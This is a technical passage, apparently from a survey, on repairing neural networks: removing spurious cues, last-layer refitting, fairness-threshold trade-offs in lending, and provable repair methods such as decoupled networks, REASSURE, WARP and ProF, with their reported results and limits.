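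Bareeva and colleagues found that real networks often break this condition. Clean pictures with pale skin or white patches scored high in the direction for reflections. Projecting out three cues (reflections, band-aids and skin-marker lines) reduced a ResNet18's accuracy on clean skin images from 83.3% to 61.0%. In a test with computer-generated birds, projecting out ten background objects reduced accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%, below the score of about 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

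### Correcting only when the cue is present

Bareeva and colleagues therefore proposed R-ClArC, which first runs the network normally and then applies the projection only if a condition is met. The condition may be that the network has predicted a class associated with the cue, that a separate detector has found the cue, or both. This also helps when a cue is misleading for one class but useful for another. For example, a classifier that should not treat stripes on a hurdle as evidence of a horse still needs stripes to recognise a zebra.

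The table shows their results on skin images. "Clean" is accuracy on ordinary images without the three cues, and "reflections" is accuracy on a test set with a reflection added to every image.

| When the projection applies | ResNet18 clean | ResNet18 reflections | VGG16 clean | VGG16 reflections | EfficientNet-B0 clean | EfficientNet-B0 reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3% | 50.1% | 79.5% | 20.1% | 85.3% | 57.9% |
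| Always | 61.0% | 45.1% | 63.8% | 56.8% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| Associated class predicted | 83.3% | 59.5% | 78.2% | 47.7% | 78.6% | 65.7% |
| Cue detected | 83.0% | 46.2% | 79.2% | 27.6% | 83.5% | 59.8% |
| Both | 83.0% | 50.3% | 79.2% | 27.4% | 84.4% | 63.0% |

The conditional versions preserved most of the accuracy on clean images. On images with reflections, they did better than constant projection for ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, but worse for VGG16. Requiring both conditions raised VGG16's accuracy by about seven points, compared with almost 37 for constant projection. On ResNet18, projecting only when the detector found a cue was worse than no repair. Bareeva and colleagues point out that the conditions sometimes fail to trigger the correction when an image needs it.

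They also measured the share of each prediction that the network based on the area containing the cue. For ResNet18 on the original skin images, this share was 9.1% before the repair and 8.6% after the repair with both conditions. Some of the accuracy was therefore preserved because the repair changed very little. Even constant projection reduced the share only to 8.2%, so removing a single direction for each cue may not be enough.

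### Refitting the last layer

Another repair keeps all the network's features and changes how it combines them. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrain only the last layer on a small set of images in which the cue no longer predicts the class. They call this deep feature reweighting (DFR).

Suppose a bird classifier has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. If its score is bird + 2 × background, a water bird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network calls it a land bird. In a balanced set, half the birds of each type are on land, so the background doesn't help predict the type. Refitting the weights on this set might change the score to 2 × bird, which gives the water bird +2 and classifies it correctly.

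This works only if the network has learned a good feature for the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues tested that on Waterbirds, where only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against the "wrong" background. They divided the test images into four groups by bird and background, and the network's accuracy on the worst group was 73.8%. Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised this to 93.7%. A network trained without any wrong-background images scored 38.4% on the original test images and 94% on the grey ones. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

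These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which may explain why their bird features were so good. But networks without that training gave similar results on pictures that joined a simple digit to a second image. Even when a network relied entirely on the digit, refitting its last layer could often recover the second image's class. Refitting failed when the digit predicted the class perfectly in training and the second image was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to classify.

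Refitting the last layer can also fail when one feature responds to both the object and the cue. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace this to global average pooling, a step in which many image classifiers average each feature over the whole picture. A feature may respond to a digit in one place and a car in another, and the average combines both responses into one number. The last layer can change the weight on that number but cannot separate the two responses.

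Chew and Wang used pictures that each contained a digit and a photograph. They replaced one or the other with its counterpart from another picture and measured how much the network's output changed. In an ordinary network, the photograph accounted for 69.9% of the effect. Refitting the last layer raised this to 81.6%, still below the 95.6% of a network trained without the misleading link.

The paper proposes DAR, which replaces the plain average with a weighted one and calculates new weights for every image. DAR trains the weighting step and the last layer on the same balanced data that DFR uses. It raised the photograph's share to 95.2%. Across six image benchmarks, DFR raised accuracy by 5.4 to 23.4 points on the groups that broke the misleading pattern, and DAR added another 1.2 to 4.0 points. DAR gave no clear advantage on coloured digits, where the cue covers the same pixels as the object.

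The balance of the new data matters more than the refitting itself. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that refitting the last layer gave significant gains only when its data was better balanced than the training data, and that worse balance made the results worse. They used two image and two text benchmarks, and varied the ratio of small groups to large ones from 0.05 to 1, separately for training and refitting. Earlier researchers had instead reported a "free lunch", in which refitting helped even on data as unbalanced as the training set.

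Some methods improve the balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting multiplies each example's influence by e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original model gives the correct class and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as an image of the same class with p = 0.9. Images that contradict the cue tend to have a low p, so they gain influence, but a mislabeled image would too.

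### Results on medical images

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared projection and refitting with other repairs under difficult conditions. Its datasets included two medical ones. One of these, Camelyon17, contains images of healthy and cancerous tissue, and the cue was a difference in colour between images from two hospitals. In one version, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. In a second version, only the cancerous tissue was unevenly split. Each version had 1,000 images for training and validation, so the smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images.

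The other medical dataset, Follicles, has 1,507 images of ovarian follicles. The classifier should judge maturity by the layers of cells, but mature follicles are usually larger, so size acts as a cue.

The table gives average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue, then accuracy for the worst group. Group DRO continues training the whole network with more weight on groups that have high error. CFKD generates altered images that change the model's answer. An expert checks whether the true class has also changed, and CFKD fine-tunes the model on the images where it has not.

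| Repair | Camelyon17, both classes uneven | Camelyon17, one class uneven | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% / 9.2% | 75.4% / 42.1% | 72.5% / 48.1% |
| Last-layer refitting | 63.2% / 23.0% | 81.8% / 60.5% | 82.7% / 70.8% |
| Group DRO | 72.6% / 53.9% | 81.0% / 75.6% | 79.2% / 66.7% |
| P-ClArC with brief fine-tuning | 72.1% / 62.6% | 81.5% / 65.3% | 76.6% / 66.7% |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3% / 68.7% | 75.1% / 54.9% | 79.8% / 66.7% |
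| CFKD | 78.7% / 45.9% | 75.4% / 36.2% | 83.9% / 66.7% |

No repair was best in every test. P-ClArC raised average accuracy in all nine of the study's test settings, but its results include the effect of fine-tuning. The Follicles test set had only about 150 images, so small differences there mean little.

Last-layer refitting did better with 93 images per group on Follicles than with eight per group on most other datasets. Delzer and Bender refitted on training images to keep the comparison fair. In most cases the network already classified all of these images correctly, so the loss was too small for refitting to change the weights much. It is therefore better to refit on images the network was not trained on, as Kirichenko and colleagues recommend.

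Having only two validation images per small group also made it hard to choose good settings. In a test on hair colour, applying the projection after the first layer worked best on the validation images, but a later layer worked best on the test set. Ordinary validation accuracy was even less informative. The unrepaired model in the first Camelyon17 column scored 99.0% on its validation images, which contained the same misleading link as the training set.

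### When nobody has identified the cue

Most of these methods require someone to name the cue and label examples of it.

| Repair | Needed to build it | Needed for each new case |
|---|---|---|
| P-ClArC | Images of one class, with and without the cue | Nothing extra |
| R-ClArC | The same, plus a cue detector or a list of affected classes | A check of the condition |
| RR-ClArC | The same images as P-ClArC, plus data for fine-tuning | Nothing extra |
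| Last-layer refitting (DFR) or DAR | New, balanced images, usually with class and cue labels | Nothing extra |
| Group DRO | Class and cue labels for all training and validation images | Nothing extra |
| CFKD | An image generator and an expert to judge its images | Nothing extra |

Rank-one editing has a similar requirement, since Yang and colleagues need a copy of an image with the cue removed.

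Delzer and Bender tried to find misleading cues with SpRAy, a tool that maps which parts of each image influenced the prediction and groups similar maps together. A person then checks whether any group reflects such a cue. SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the cue was background brightness in simple artificial images. It produced no usable labels for gender in photographs of faces or for hospital colour in the first version of Camelyon17.

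In some cases SpRAy found a different pattern, grouping some tissue images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and some faces by background colour. A model's owner might want to know about those patterns, but they would not help remove the original cue. The researchers also knew which cue they were looking for and spent a long time adjusting the tool. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results.

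Poor labels can make a repair harmful. On Follicles, RR-ClArC raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. CFKD does not need cue labels, but the "expert" that judged the altered images in these experiments was another network, trained on balanced data. A human expert might do better or worse.

### Different thresholds for different groups

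Unequal outcomes between groups can be reduced without changing the network at all. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, adjust the score above which a model says yes. They define *equal opportunity* as

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1),

where Ŷ is the model's decision, A is the group and Y is the true outcome. For loans, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. *Equalised odds* also requires the same approval rate among people who would default.

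Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and past records show how many at each score level would repay.

| Score | Group A: repay | Group A: default | Group B: repay | Group B: default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 48 | 4 | 20 | 3 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Low | 6 | 30 | 8 | 48 |

If the bank approves only applicants with high scores, it approves 48 of the 60 good borrowers in group A, or 80%, but only 20 of the 40 in group B, or 50%. Approving group B applicants with medium scores as well raises that group's rate to 32 of 40, also 80%. This achieves equal opportunity but changes other measures too.

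| Measure | Group A | Group B, same threshold | Group B, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Defaulters approved | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| All applicants approved | 52% | 23% | 44% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 92% | 87% | 73% |

The gap between the two groups' approval rates among defaulters has grown from 5 points to 10, so the decisions are further from equalised odds by that measure. Approved applicants in group B are also now much less likely to repay than those in group A, although their repayment rates were fairly close before.

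Better scores would reduce some of these conflicts. A perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds because it approves every good borrower and no defaulters. However, it would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which violates *demographic parity*, the rule that both groups should have the same approval rate. Hardt and colleagues criticise that rule because it rules out perfect predictions whenever the groups repay at different rates. It would also allow a bank to choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, provided the approval rates matched.

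Equalised odds can also conflict with calibration, which means that among people with a score of, say, 0.7, about 70% repay. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group generally does not satisfy a condition equivalent to equalised odds.

Separate thresholds also violate individual fairness. If two applicants have the same medium score and differ only in their group, the one in group B gets a loan and the one in group A does not. The bank must also know each applicant's group to apply the rule. Leaving that information out of the model would not guarantee fairness either, because other details can reveal a person's group.

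### Closing a gap by making people worse off

The bank could instead reach equal opportunity by raising the threshold for group A until only 30 of its 60 good borrowers get loans. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 50% among good borrowers. Eighteen people in group A would lose loans they would have repaid, and nobody in group B would gain anything. This is called levelling down, and it looks the same as the first repair if only the gap is measured.

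Levelling down, which here means raising the approval threshold for group A instead of lowering it for group B, may also lose the bank less money. Suppose a default costs the bank five times the profit on a repaid loan. Lowering the threshold for group B adds 12 good loans and nine defaults, a net loss equal to the profit on 33 repaid loans. Raising it for group A loses 18 good loans but avoids two defaults, a net loss equal to the profit on eight. Hardt and colleagues choose the fair rule with the lowest expected loss, partly to avoid useless solutions such as refusing everyone. If that loss counts only the bank's money, the chosen rule may be one that levels down.

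Equalised odds can require some levelling down even when the bank wants to avoid it. With the lower threshold for group B, the bank approves 20% of that group's defaulters. If it keeps approval among good borrowers at 80%, it can match the groups only by approving eight defaulters in group A instead of four. Hardt and colleagues allow partly random decisions so that the groups can be matched in this way. They argue that the resulting losses give the decision-maker a reason to collect better information about the group whose outcomes are harder to predict.

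### Recent evidence on repairing unfair networks

Repairs inside the network can work without asking for each person's group. Some, such as SHARPEN, change selected neurons. Ma and colleagues also list RUNNER, which adjusts biased neurons by gradient descent, and GRFT, which trains the model to give similar outputs to similar people. When they compared their own provable method, ProF, with earlier repairs on four standard datasets, the best earlier method reduced individual unfairness by 71.44% on average.

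Delzer and Bender's hair-colour task is a useful test of group bias because gender was the misleading cue. They trained a network on 800 photographs in which almost all the blond people were women and almost all the others were men. On new photographs, its accuracy averaged 72.7% over the four combinations of gender and hair colour and was 38.2% on the worst combination.

Last-layer refitting raised average accuracy to 73.1% but lowered the worst group's accuracy to 35.8%. P-ClArC raised the worst group's accuracy only to 38.8%, while CFKD raised it to 52.1% and RR-ClArC to 55.8%. All the methods except CFKD used correct gender labels, so incorrect labels do not explain the weak results. Delzer and Bender suggest that eight photographs per group were too few to represent the variety of faces.

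Worst-group accuracy has an advantage over the accuracy gap between groups, because a repair cannot raise worst-group accuracy just by lowering accuracy for the best-served group. *Arachne* narrowed the gap in its gender classifier mostly in that way.

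## Can a repair be proved correct, and what does the proof cover?

After most of the repairs described so far, the owner can only test the new model on held-out examples and count the remaining errors. For a provable repair, the owner states what the network must do on certain inputs, and a solver looks for new weights that are mathematically guaranteed to do it. Some solvers can also prove that no such weights exist, which a heuristic search like Arachne's cannot do.

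Sotoudeh and Thakur distinguish two versions of the problem. *Point repair* covers a finite list of inputs. For each input x on the list, the repaired network N′ must satisfy

A N′(x) ≤ b,

which is a set of linear inequalities on the output scores. If the road-sign company lists fifty photographs of stickered stop signs, it can require the score for "stop" to exceed each of the other 42 scores by some margin, which makes 2,100 inequalities.

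*Region repair* covers every input in a shape with flat sides, such as a line segment or a polygon. For example, the line segment between a photograph of a clean stop sign and the same photograph with a sticker added contains images of the sticker at every opacity. There are infinitely many of these images, so they could not all be tested one by one.

### Why it is hard to solve for the weights

Many networks use a non-linear function called ReLU, which outputs a unit's total if it is positive and zero otherwise. New weights change these totals, and if a total changes sign, the unit turns on or off and the formula that described the old network no longer applies.

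Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, repaired networks with software built to check them. Such software normally takes fixed weights and searches for an input that breaks a rule. They instead fixed the inputs and searched for weights that make the network obey the rule.

One small network in their paper has two hidden units and two classes. For the input (3, 4), the first hidden unit's total is 1×3 − 2×4 = −5, so it is off. The second unit's total is 2×3 − 1×4 = 2. The class scores are −2 and 2, and the second class wins. If the four weights in the first layer change by w₁ to w₄, the first class's score becomes

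max(0, 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) − max(0, 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2),

and the second class's score is the negative of this. The first class can win outright only if the first unit turns on, and for that w₁ or w₃ must exceed 5/7. Smaller changes to those two weights have no effect at all.

In a larger network, the solver may have to consider a huge number of on-off combinations. Goldberger and colleagues change only one layer, because unknown weights in different layers would multiply one another. Even then the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, this approach repaired an aircraft network on only three inputs in a few days.

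### The decoupled network

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the search by fixing in advance which units are on. Their decoupled network contains two copies of the original. The first keeps the old weights and is used only to determine this on-off pattern. The second computes the output using that pattern and the new weights.

With the pattern fixed, every unit in the second copy either passes on its total or outputs zero. The output then depends linearly on the change, Δ, in any one layer's weights:

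N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ,

where Jₓ is a table of constants for input x. This equation is exact for the decoupled network. Putting it into the inequalities above gives a linear programme, a problem in which both the constraints and the quantity to minimise are linear. Standard software solves such problems quickly. The quantity here is the size of Δ, such as its ℓ1 size, the sum of the absolute changes to the weights.

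Sotoudeh and Thakur's toy network with three internal units shows the calculation. It outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. Suppose the first output should lie between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. The decoupled network gives

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ and N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

The smallest solution is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0. The new outputs are −0.8 and −0.2, each on the edge of its permitted range.

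Fu and Li point out two drawbacks of the method. The second copy of the weights doubles the number of parameters, and the output can jump. In an ordinary network, a unit's total is zero when it turns on, so the output changes gradually. But in a decoupled network, the old weights decide when the unit turns on, and by then its total under the new weights may be well above zero.

### What a guarantee adds to a finite list

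Sotoudeh and Thakur tested point repair on SqueezeNet, using nine classes and 752 photographs that image classifiers often misclassify. Before the repair, the network classified 18.6% of them correctly. They tried repairing each of ten layers in turn. For seven layers, they found a repair that made the network classify all 752 photographs correctly. The solver proved that no such repair existed for two others, and it ran out of time on the last.

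The best repair took about eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning the whole network lowered it by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings. The comparison somewhat favours the solver, because the researchers reported the layer whose repair lowered accuracy the least on the same test images.

Fine-tuning also corrected all 752 photographs, and anyone can confirm either result by running the network on them. For a finite list, a proof of correctness adds little to a test. The solver's main advantages are that it finds the smallest change and can show when a layer has no solution.

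A proof is more useful for a region than for a set of points. In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur drew 100 lines, each from a clear handwritten digit to a foggy version of it, and required the repaired network to give the right answer everywhere along them. The repair doesn't move the switching points, so the network is still linear on each stretch between them. A linear function that meets a linear requirement at both ends of a stretch meets it everywhere in between. The 100 lines therefore reduced to 16,024 points, which the solver could treat as a point repair.

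Repairing the third layer raised accuracy on a separate set of foggy digits from 19.5% to 65.5% but lowered accuracy on clear digits by 5.9 points. Repairing the second layer instead raised foggy-digit accuracy to 62.4% and lowered clear-digit accuracy by 2.4 points. Fine-tuning on sampled points with one group of settings reached 79.5% on foggy digits and lost 3.2 points on clear ones, but with another group it lost 31.4 points on clear digits. The guarantee held on every line, but the repair did not generalise better than fine-tuning with the better settings.

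Finding all the switching points becomes too slow in more than two dimensions. An aircraft collision-avoidance network takes five numbers as input, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired it on ten two-dimensional slices of its input space. The repair also corrected 94.7% of 5,466 known errors outside those slices, and broke none of 5,466 correct answers. The safety rule allowed either of two instructions to the pilot, but a linear programme cannot express "either, or", so the researchers required whichever of the two the original network had scored higher at each corner point.

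### A small change to the weights can be a large change in behaviour

Minimising the change to the weights is supposed to protect the rest of the network's behaviour. Suppose the last layer scores an input by w·h, where h lists two features and w = (1, −1). A positive score means "stop". A stop sign with h = (1, 2) scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network misclassifies it. The owner requires a score of at least 0.5.

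The score has to rise by 1.5. The second feature is 2 and the first is 1, so changing the second weight moves the score twice as much as changing the first by the same amount. The smallest ℓ1 change raises the second weight by 0.75, giving w = (1, −0.25) and a score of 0.5. But this repair creates a new error on a different sign with h = (1, 3), whose score was correctly negative at −2 and is now 1 − 0.75 = +0.25.

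Raising the first weight by 1.5 instead gives w = (2.5, −1). This change is twice as large, but it also raises the first sign's score to 0.5, and it keeps the second sign correct with a score of −0.5. The solver returned the smaller change because the second sign was not in the problem. If the owner adds that sign and requires it to score −0.25 or less, the smallest change that meets both requirements gives w = (2, −0.75), a total change of 1.25.

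Fu and Li found the same effect on a much larger scale in a digit classifier with planted watermarks. These are secret images that the network was made to misclassify so that its maker can prove ownership, and they work much like a backdoor. Goldberger and colleagues had removed them by making the smallest change to the weights that would do so. Removing one watermark lowered test accuracy from 96.8% to 87.5%, removing five lowered it to 57.1%, and removing 100 lowered it to 5.1%, which is worse than guessing among ten digits.

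*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) has the solver minimise prediction error on a sample of the original data while also limiting the change to the weights. This protects the network's behaviour more directly than limiting the weight change alone, but only as far as the sample represents that behaviour, and an owner without suitable data cannot use the method. The solver also needs a yes-or-no variable for each switch on each input, unless the repair is to the last layer.

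### Patches confined to the faulty region

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, keeps the original weights and directly limits how much the network's behaviour changes. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions. In each region, every unit is either always on or always off, so the output is a linear function of the input. REASSURE finds the region containing the input the network gets wrong and builds a patch for that region.

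In one example, the output should lie between 0 and 2. In one region the network computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, so the input (0.9, 0.9) gives 2.6. A linear programme finds the smallest linear correction that works throughout the region, p(x) = −½x₁ − ½x₂, which lowers the output for that input to 1.7.

On its own, p would change the output everywhere. REASSURE therefore adds a small support network, g, that outputs 1 inside the region and drops quickly to 0 outside it. The patch is

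h(x) = max(0, p(x) + Kg(x) − K) − max(0, −p(x) + Kg(x) − K),

where K is at least as large as p ever gets. Inside the region g = 1, so the K terms cancel and h equals p. Where g = 0, neither maximum can be above zero, so h = 0.

Fu and Li prove that a patch always exists. If g drops steeply enough, regions that do not touch A keep exactly the same outputs, and neighbouring regions that obeyed the rule still obey it. On the watermarked classifier, REASSURE removed all 100 watermarks and left accuracy at 96.8%.

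REASSURE's patches also did better in its own paper's tests on a simplified aircraft network. Repairing 87 faulty regions with REASSURE lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%, while a decoupled repair of the first layer lowered it to 85.6%. Decoupling the last layer instead made 66% of the correct regions in a matching test wrong.

A repair proved correct for specific inputs may not generalise to others. Fu and Li took misclassified digits from a 10,000-image test set, repaired them, and measured accuracy on that same set. Repairing 100 digits raised accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%. Since 100 images are 1% of the set, the repair appears to have corrected the listed digits and almost nothing else. For the road-sign company, a patch for one photograph of a stickered sign would be of little use on a photograph taken from a different angle.

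Fu and Li also suggest attaching the patch at a later layer, where similar images have similar internal values. The patch may then correct other images of the same kind, but it is no longer confined to a region of the input space. They tested this on 50 photographs misclassified by a version of AlexNet, an older image classifier. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%, while a decoupled repair reduced it to 68.9%. Fu and Li did not measure how many errors beyond those 50 the patches corrected.

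### Keeping the original architecture

Decoupled and patched networks differ in structure from the original, which may be a problem for software or hardware built around the old design. Architecture-preserving repair avoids this by changing only the values of existing weights. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Thakur and others, 2023) presents a method for this called APRNN.

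When a network has only one set of weights, a repair can change which units are on or off. A method can avoid this by changing only the last layer, which has no such units after it. It can also give the solver a variable for each unit's on/off state, as Majd and colleagues do, but the problem then grows quickly. A third option is to solve an approximation of the problem and check the answer on the real network.

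*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) takes the last approach for Transformers that classify text. Hsu and colleagues tested it on BERT and DistilBERT, two widely used language models. WARP changes the second-to-last layer, which has 768 × 768 weights. Hsu and colleagues argue that the last layer, with only 2 × 768 weights, leaves too little freedom to correct many sentences at once. But with the default settings, their solver also chooses only 2 × 768 numbers in each round, although different rounds can change the layer in different directions.

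WARP first fine-tunes that layer and the last one for up to 30 steps on eight examples, to make the scores more responsive to weight changes. It then estimates how each change would affect the *gap*, the right class's score minus the highest other score. The solver looks for a small change that raises the gap to at least 1 for every sentence on the repair list and keeps it at 0.3 or more for every sentence on a second list, whose correct answers are to be protected. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, so WARP recalculates it and solves again until every repair has succeeded on the real network.

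### What WARP guarantees

WARP's first guarantee is that every listed error is fixed, which holds because the program stops only once they all are. If it never reaches that point, there is no guarantee. Whether the second list is protected depends on the approximation. In one test, 786 of 800 protected reviews kept the required gap. The other 14 fell slightly short, but the model still classified them correctly.

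A further guarantee covers small changes to a repaired input. If L limits how fast the gap can change, the answer stays the same within a distance of

ε = gap / 2L,

because the gap can lose at most half its value over that distance. However, the distance is between lists of internal numbers, measured just before the repaired layer, and nobody knows which rewordings of a sentence fall within it. In the DistilBERT test on film reviews, the typical attack sentence was 36.9 times the guaranteed distance from the nearest repaired one.

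WARP corrected every sentence on its repair lists, which held between 47 and 108 examples. It also generalised to new attack sentences: for DistilBERT on film reviews, accuracy on these rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, compared with 50.2% after fine-tuning all layers. But the side effects were severe. When Hsu and colleagues tested each repaired model on texts it had classified correctly just before the repair, it misclassified between 7.3% and 16.2% of them.

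The next table shows how the results for DistilBERT changed with the number of protected reviews.

| Protected reviews | Other correct answers preserved | New attack sentences correct | Median guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% | 1.057 |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% | 0.305 |
| 200 | 79.8% | 72.0% | 0.255 |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% | 0.211 |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% | 0.138 |

When the repair was run with nothing protected, it met every requirement but ruined the model. That version also had by far the largest guaranteed distance around its repaired sentences. A strong guarantee on the repair list is therefore no evidence that the rest of the model still works.

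### A proof of fairness for similar people

Ma and colleagues published ProF in May 2026. It guarantees individual fairness for everyone similar to any person on a repair list. As before, similar people differ only in a protected attribute, though some tests also allow a small difference in another attribute, such as one working hour a week.

ProF first calculates how far the network's internal values can vary across a whole group of similar people. The method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number with a range and passes the ranges through the layers. In Ma and colleagues' example, a protected attribute x₁ lies between 0 and 8 and another attribute x₂ between −1 and 1. Two hidden units compute

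h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 6x₂),

so each lies between 0 and 14. The final score is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, and a score of zero or more means "yes". The ranges put the score between −1.8 and 1.

A person with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0 scores 0.2, while a similar person with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 1 scores −0.6, so the network is unfair. No one in this group can score below −0.6. The calculated minimum of −1.8 would require both units to reach 14 at once, which is impossible because a large x₂ raises one and lowers the other. Ranges calculated this way always include every possible value, but may also include impossible ones.

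ProF starts with a brief fine-tuning step that provides no guarantee by itself. For 200 rounds, it narrows the ranges in the layer before the last, using up to 500 training examples to preserve accuracy.

The second step changes the last layer by as little as possible, subject to a condition for each person i on the repair list: either everyone similar to i gets "yes", or everyone similar to i gets "no". Let LBᵢ and UBᵢ be lower and upper limits on the scores in that group. ProF expresses the choice with a variable Zᵢ that must be 0 or 1:

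LBᵢ ≥ −M(1 − Zᵢ) and UBᵢ < MZᵢ,

where M is a very large number. If Zᵢ = 1, the lowest score must be at least zero, so everyone gets "yes". If Zᵢ = 0, the highest score must be below zero, so everyone gets "no". A problem that combines such whole-number choices with linear constraints is a mixed-integer linear programme. This one needs one choice per listed person, however large the network is.

Two refinements make the problem manageable. First, ProF tracks how each unit depends on the inputs, which excludes many impossible combinations. In the example, each of the two weights then needs to change by only about 0.049, compared with 0.064 using the plain ranges. Second, ProF deals with the fact that the score multiplies unknown weights by unknown internal values. It uses duality, a standard result about linear programmes, to replace the worst-case score with an equivalent expression without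 the internal values, so every remaining term is linear.

### ProF's results

Ma and colleagues tested ProF on four datasets of personal records, covering income (Adult), reoffending (Compas), creditworthiness (German Credit) and bank customers (Bank). In every test, ProF removed all the unfairness for the 100 people on the repair list.

To measure generalisation, the researchers counted how many people in each full dataset would get a different answer if their protected attribute changed. The table compares ProF with GRFT, the best of the earlier methods.

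| Dataset and attribute | Unfair before | Unfair after GRFT | Unfair after ProF | Accuracy before | Accuracy after ProF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas, age | 44.86% | 19.91% | 0.49% | 73.85% | 70.28% |
| Adult, age | 21.64% | 2.38% | 0.83% | 85.24% | 83.67% |
| Compas, race | 8.77% | 2.37% | 0.00% | 73.85% | 72.47% |
| Adult, race | 4.15% | 0.64% | 1.48% | 85.24% | 82.05% |
| German Credit, age | 2.90% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 72.67% | 69.67% |
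| Adult, gender | 2.74% | 0.98% | 0.79% | 85.24% | 82.50% |
| German Credit, gender | 2.60% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 72.67% | 69.67% |
| Compas, gender | 1.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 73.85% | 72.06% |
| Bank, age | 1.12% | 0.56% | 0.29% | 89.53% | 89.35% |

On average, ProF reduced unfairness on the full datasets by 95.93%, compared with 71.44% for GRFT. On 100,000 artificial records drawn at random from all possible inputs, the reductions were 93.16% for ProF and 72.67% for GRFT. ProF lowered accuracy by an average of 2.27 points and took about 18 seconds per repair.

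Those averages depend heavily on the two largest problems, age bias in Compas and in Adult. For race in Adult, ProF reduced unfairness by only about 64% and did worse than GRFT. Ma and colleagues also ran four programs that search for unfair cases. After the repair, these found 84% to 95% fewer cases on average, but for race in Adult, one of them still found 74% as many as before.

All these figures are measurements. The proof covers only the 100 people on the repair list and everyone similar to them. If similar people can differ only in a protected attribute with two possible values, that is 200 records, and the owner could run the model on all of them. The proof is more valuable when similar people can also differ in a continuous quantity, because it then covers infinitely many records. With these looser definitions of similarity, ProF still removed all the unfairness on its repair lists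 and reduced it by about 92% elsewhere.

The guarantee also covers only whether similar people get the same answer, not whether that answer is right. A lending model that refused every applicant would satisfy it. ProF discourages such solutions by preserving accuracy on a sample and keeping the final change small, but the fairness proof covers neither safeguard.

### How far the proofs reach

Provable repair has worked on some large networks, but usually for a short list of inputs or a change near the output.

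| Method | Inputs that the guarantee covers | Networks repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberger and colleagues | Listed inputs | Digit classifier with 150 hidden units; aircraft network with 13,350 weights |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur, points | Listed inputs | SqueezeNet, with 727,626 weights |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur, regions | Lines and flat slices | Digit classifier with 88,010 weights; aircraft network with 13,350 |
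| Fu and Li | The linear region around each faulty input | Aircraft network with about 3,000 weights; digit classifier with 512 hidden units |
| Fu and Li, later layer | Listed images and a region of internal values around each | AlexNet variant with about 60 million weights |
| Hsu and colleagues | Listed sentences and nearby internal values | BERT and DistilBERT, changing a layer of 589,824 weights |
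| Ma and colleagues | Everyone similar to 100 listed people | Classifiers of personal records, sizes not stated |

A proof also describes an idealised network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. When an input is very close to the boundary between two classes, the answer can depend on the software that runs the network. The competition's organisers therefore fixed the software versions and reran every claimed violation of a rule.

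Rounding matters especially for repair because the smallest sufficient change tends to leave scores exactly at the required limit, as in Sotoudeh and Thakur's toy network. An owner can allow for this by requiring a margin, as Hsu and colleagues do, and by retesting the listed inputs on the system that will run the model.

The most important limit on a proof is that it covers only the inputs its specification describes. The road-sign company can require the right answer for fifty stickered photographs, or for every opacity of the sticker on those photographs, but it cannot write inequalities that describe every photograph of a stickered stop sign. The proof may therefore not cover crooked stickers or photographs taken at dusk.

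A proof covers only the faults that someone specified. If the supplier planted a second backdoor with a different trigger, a repair proved correct for the yellow sticker would leave it in place. The same limit applies to damage caused by the repair. The solver will protect a 60 km/h sign if the company lists it, but the company has to rely on statistical tests for signs it doesn't list.

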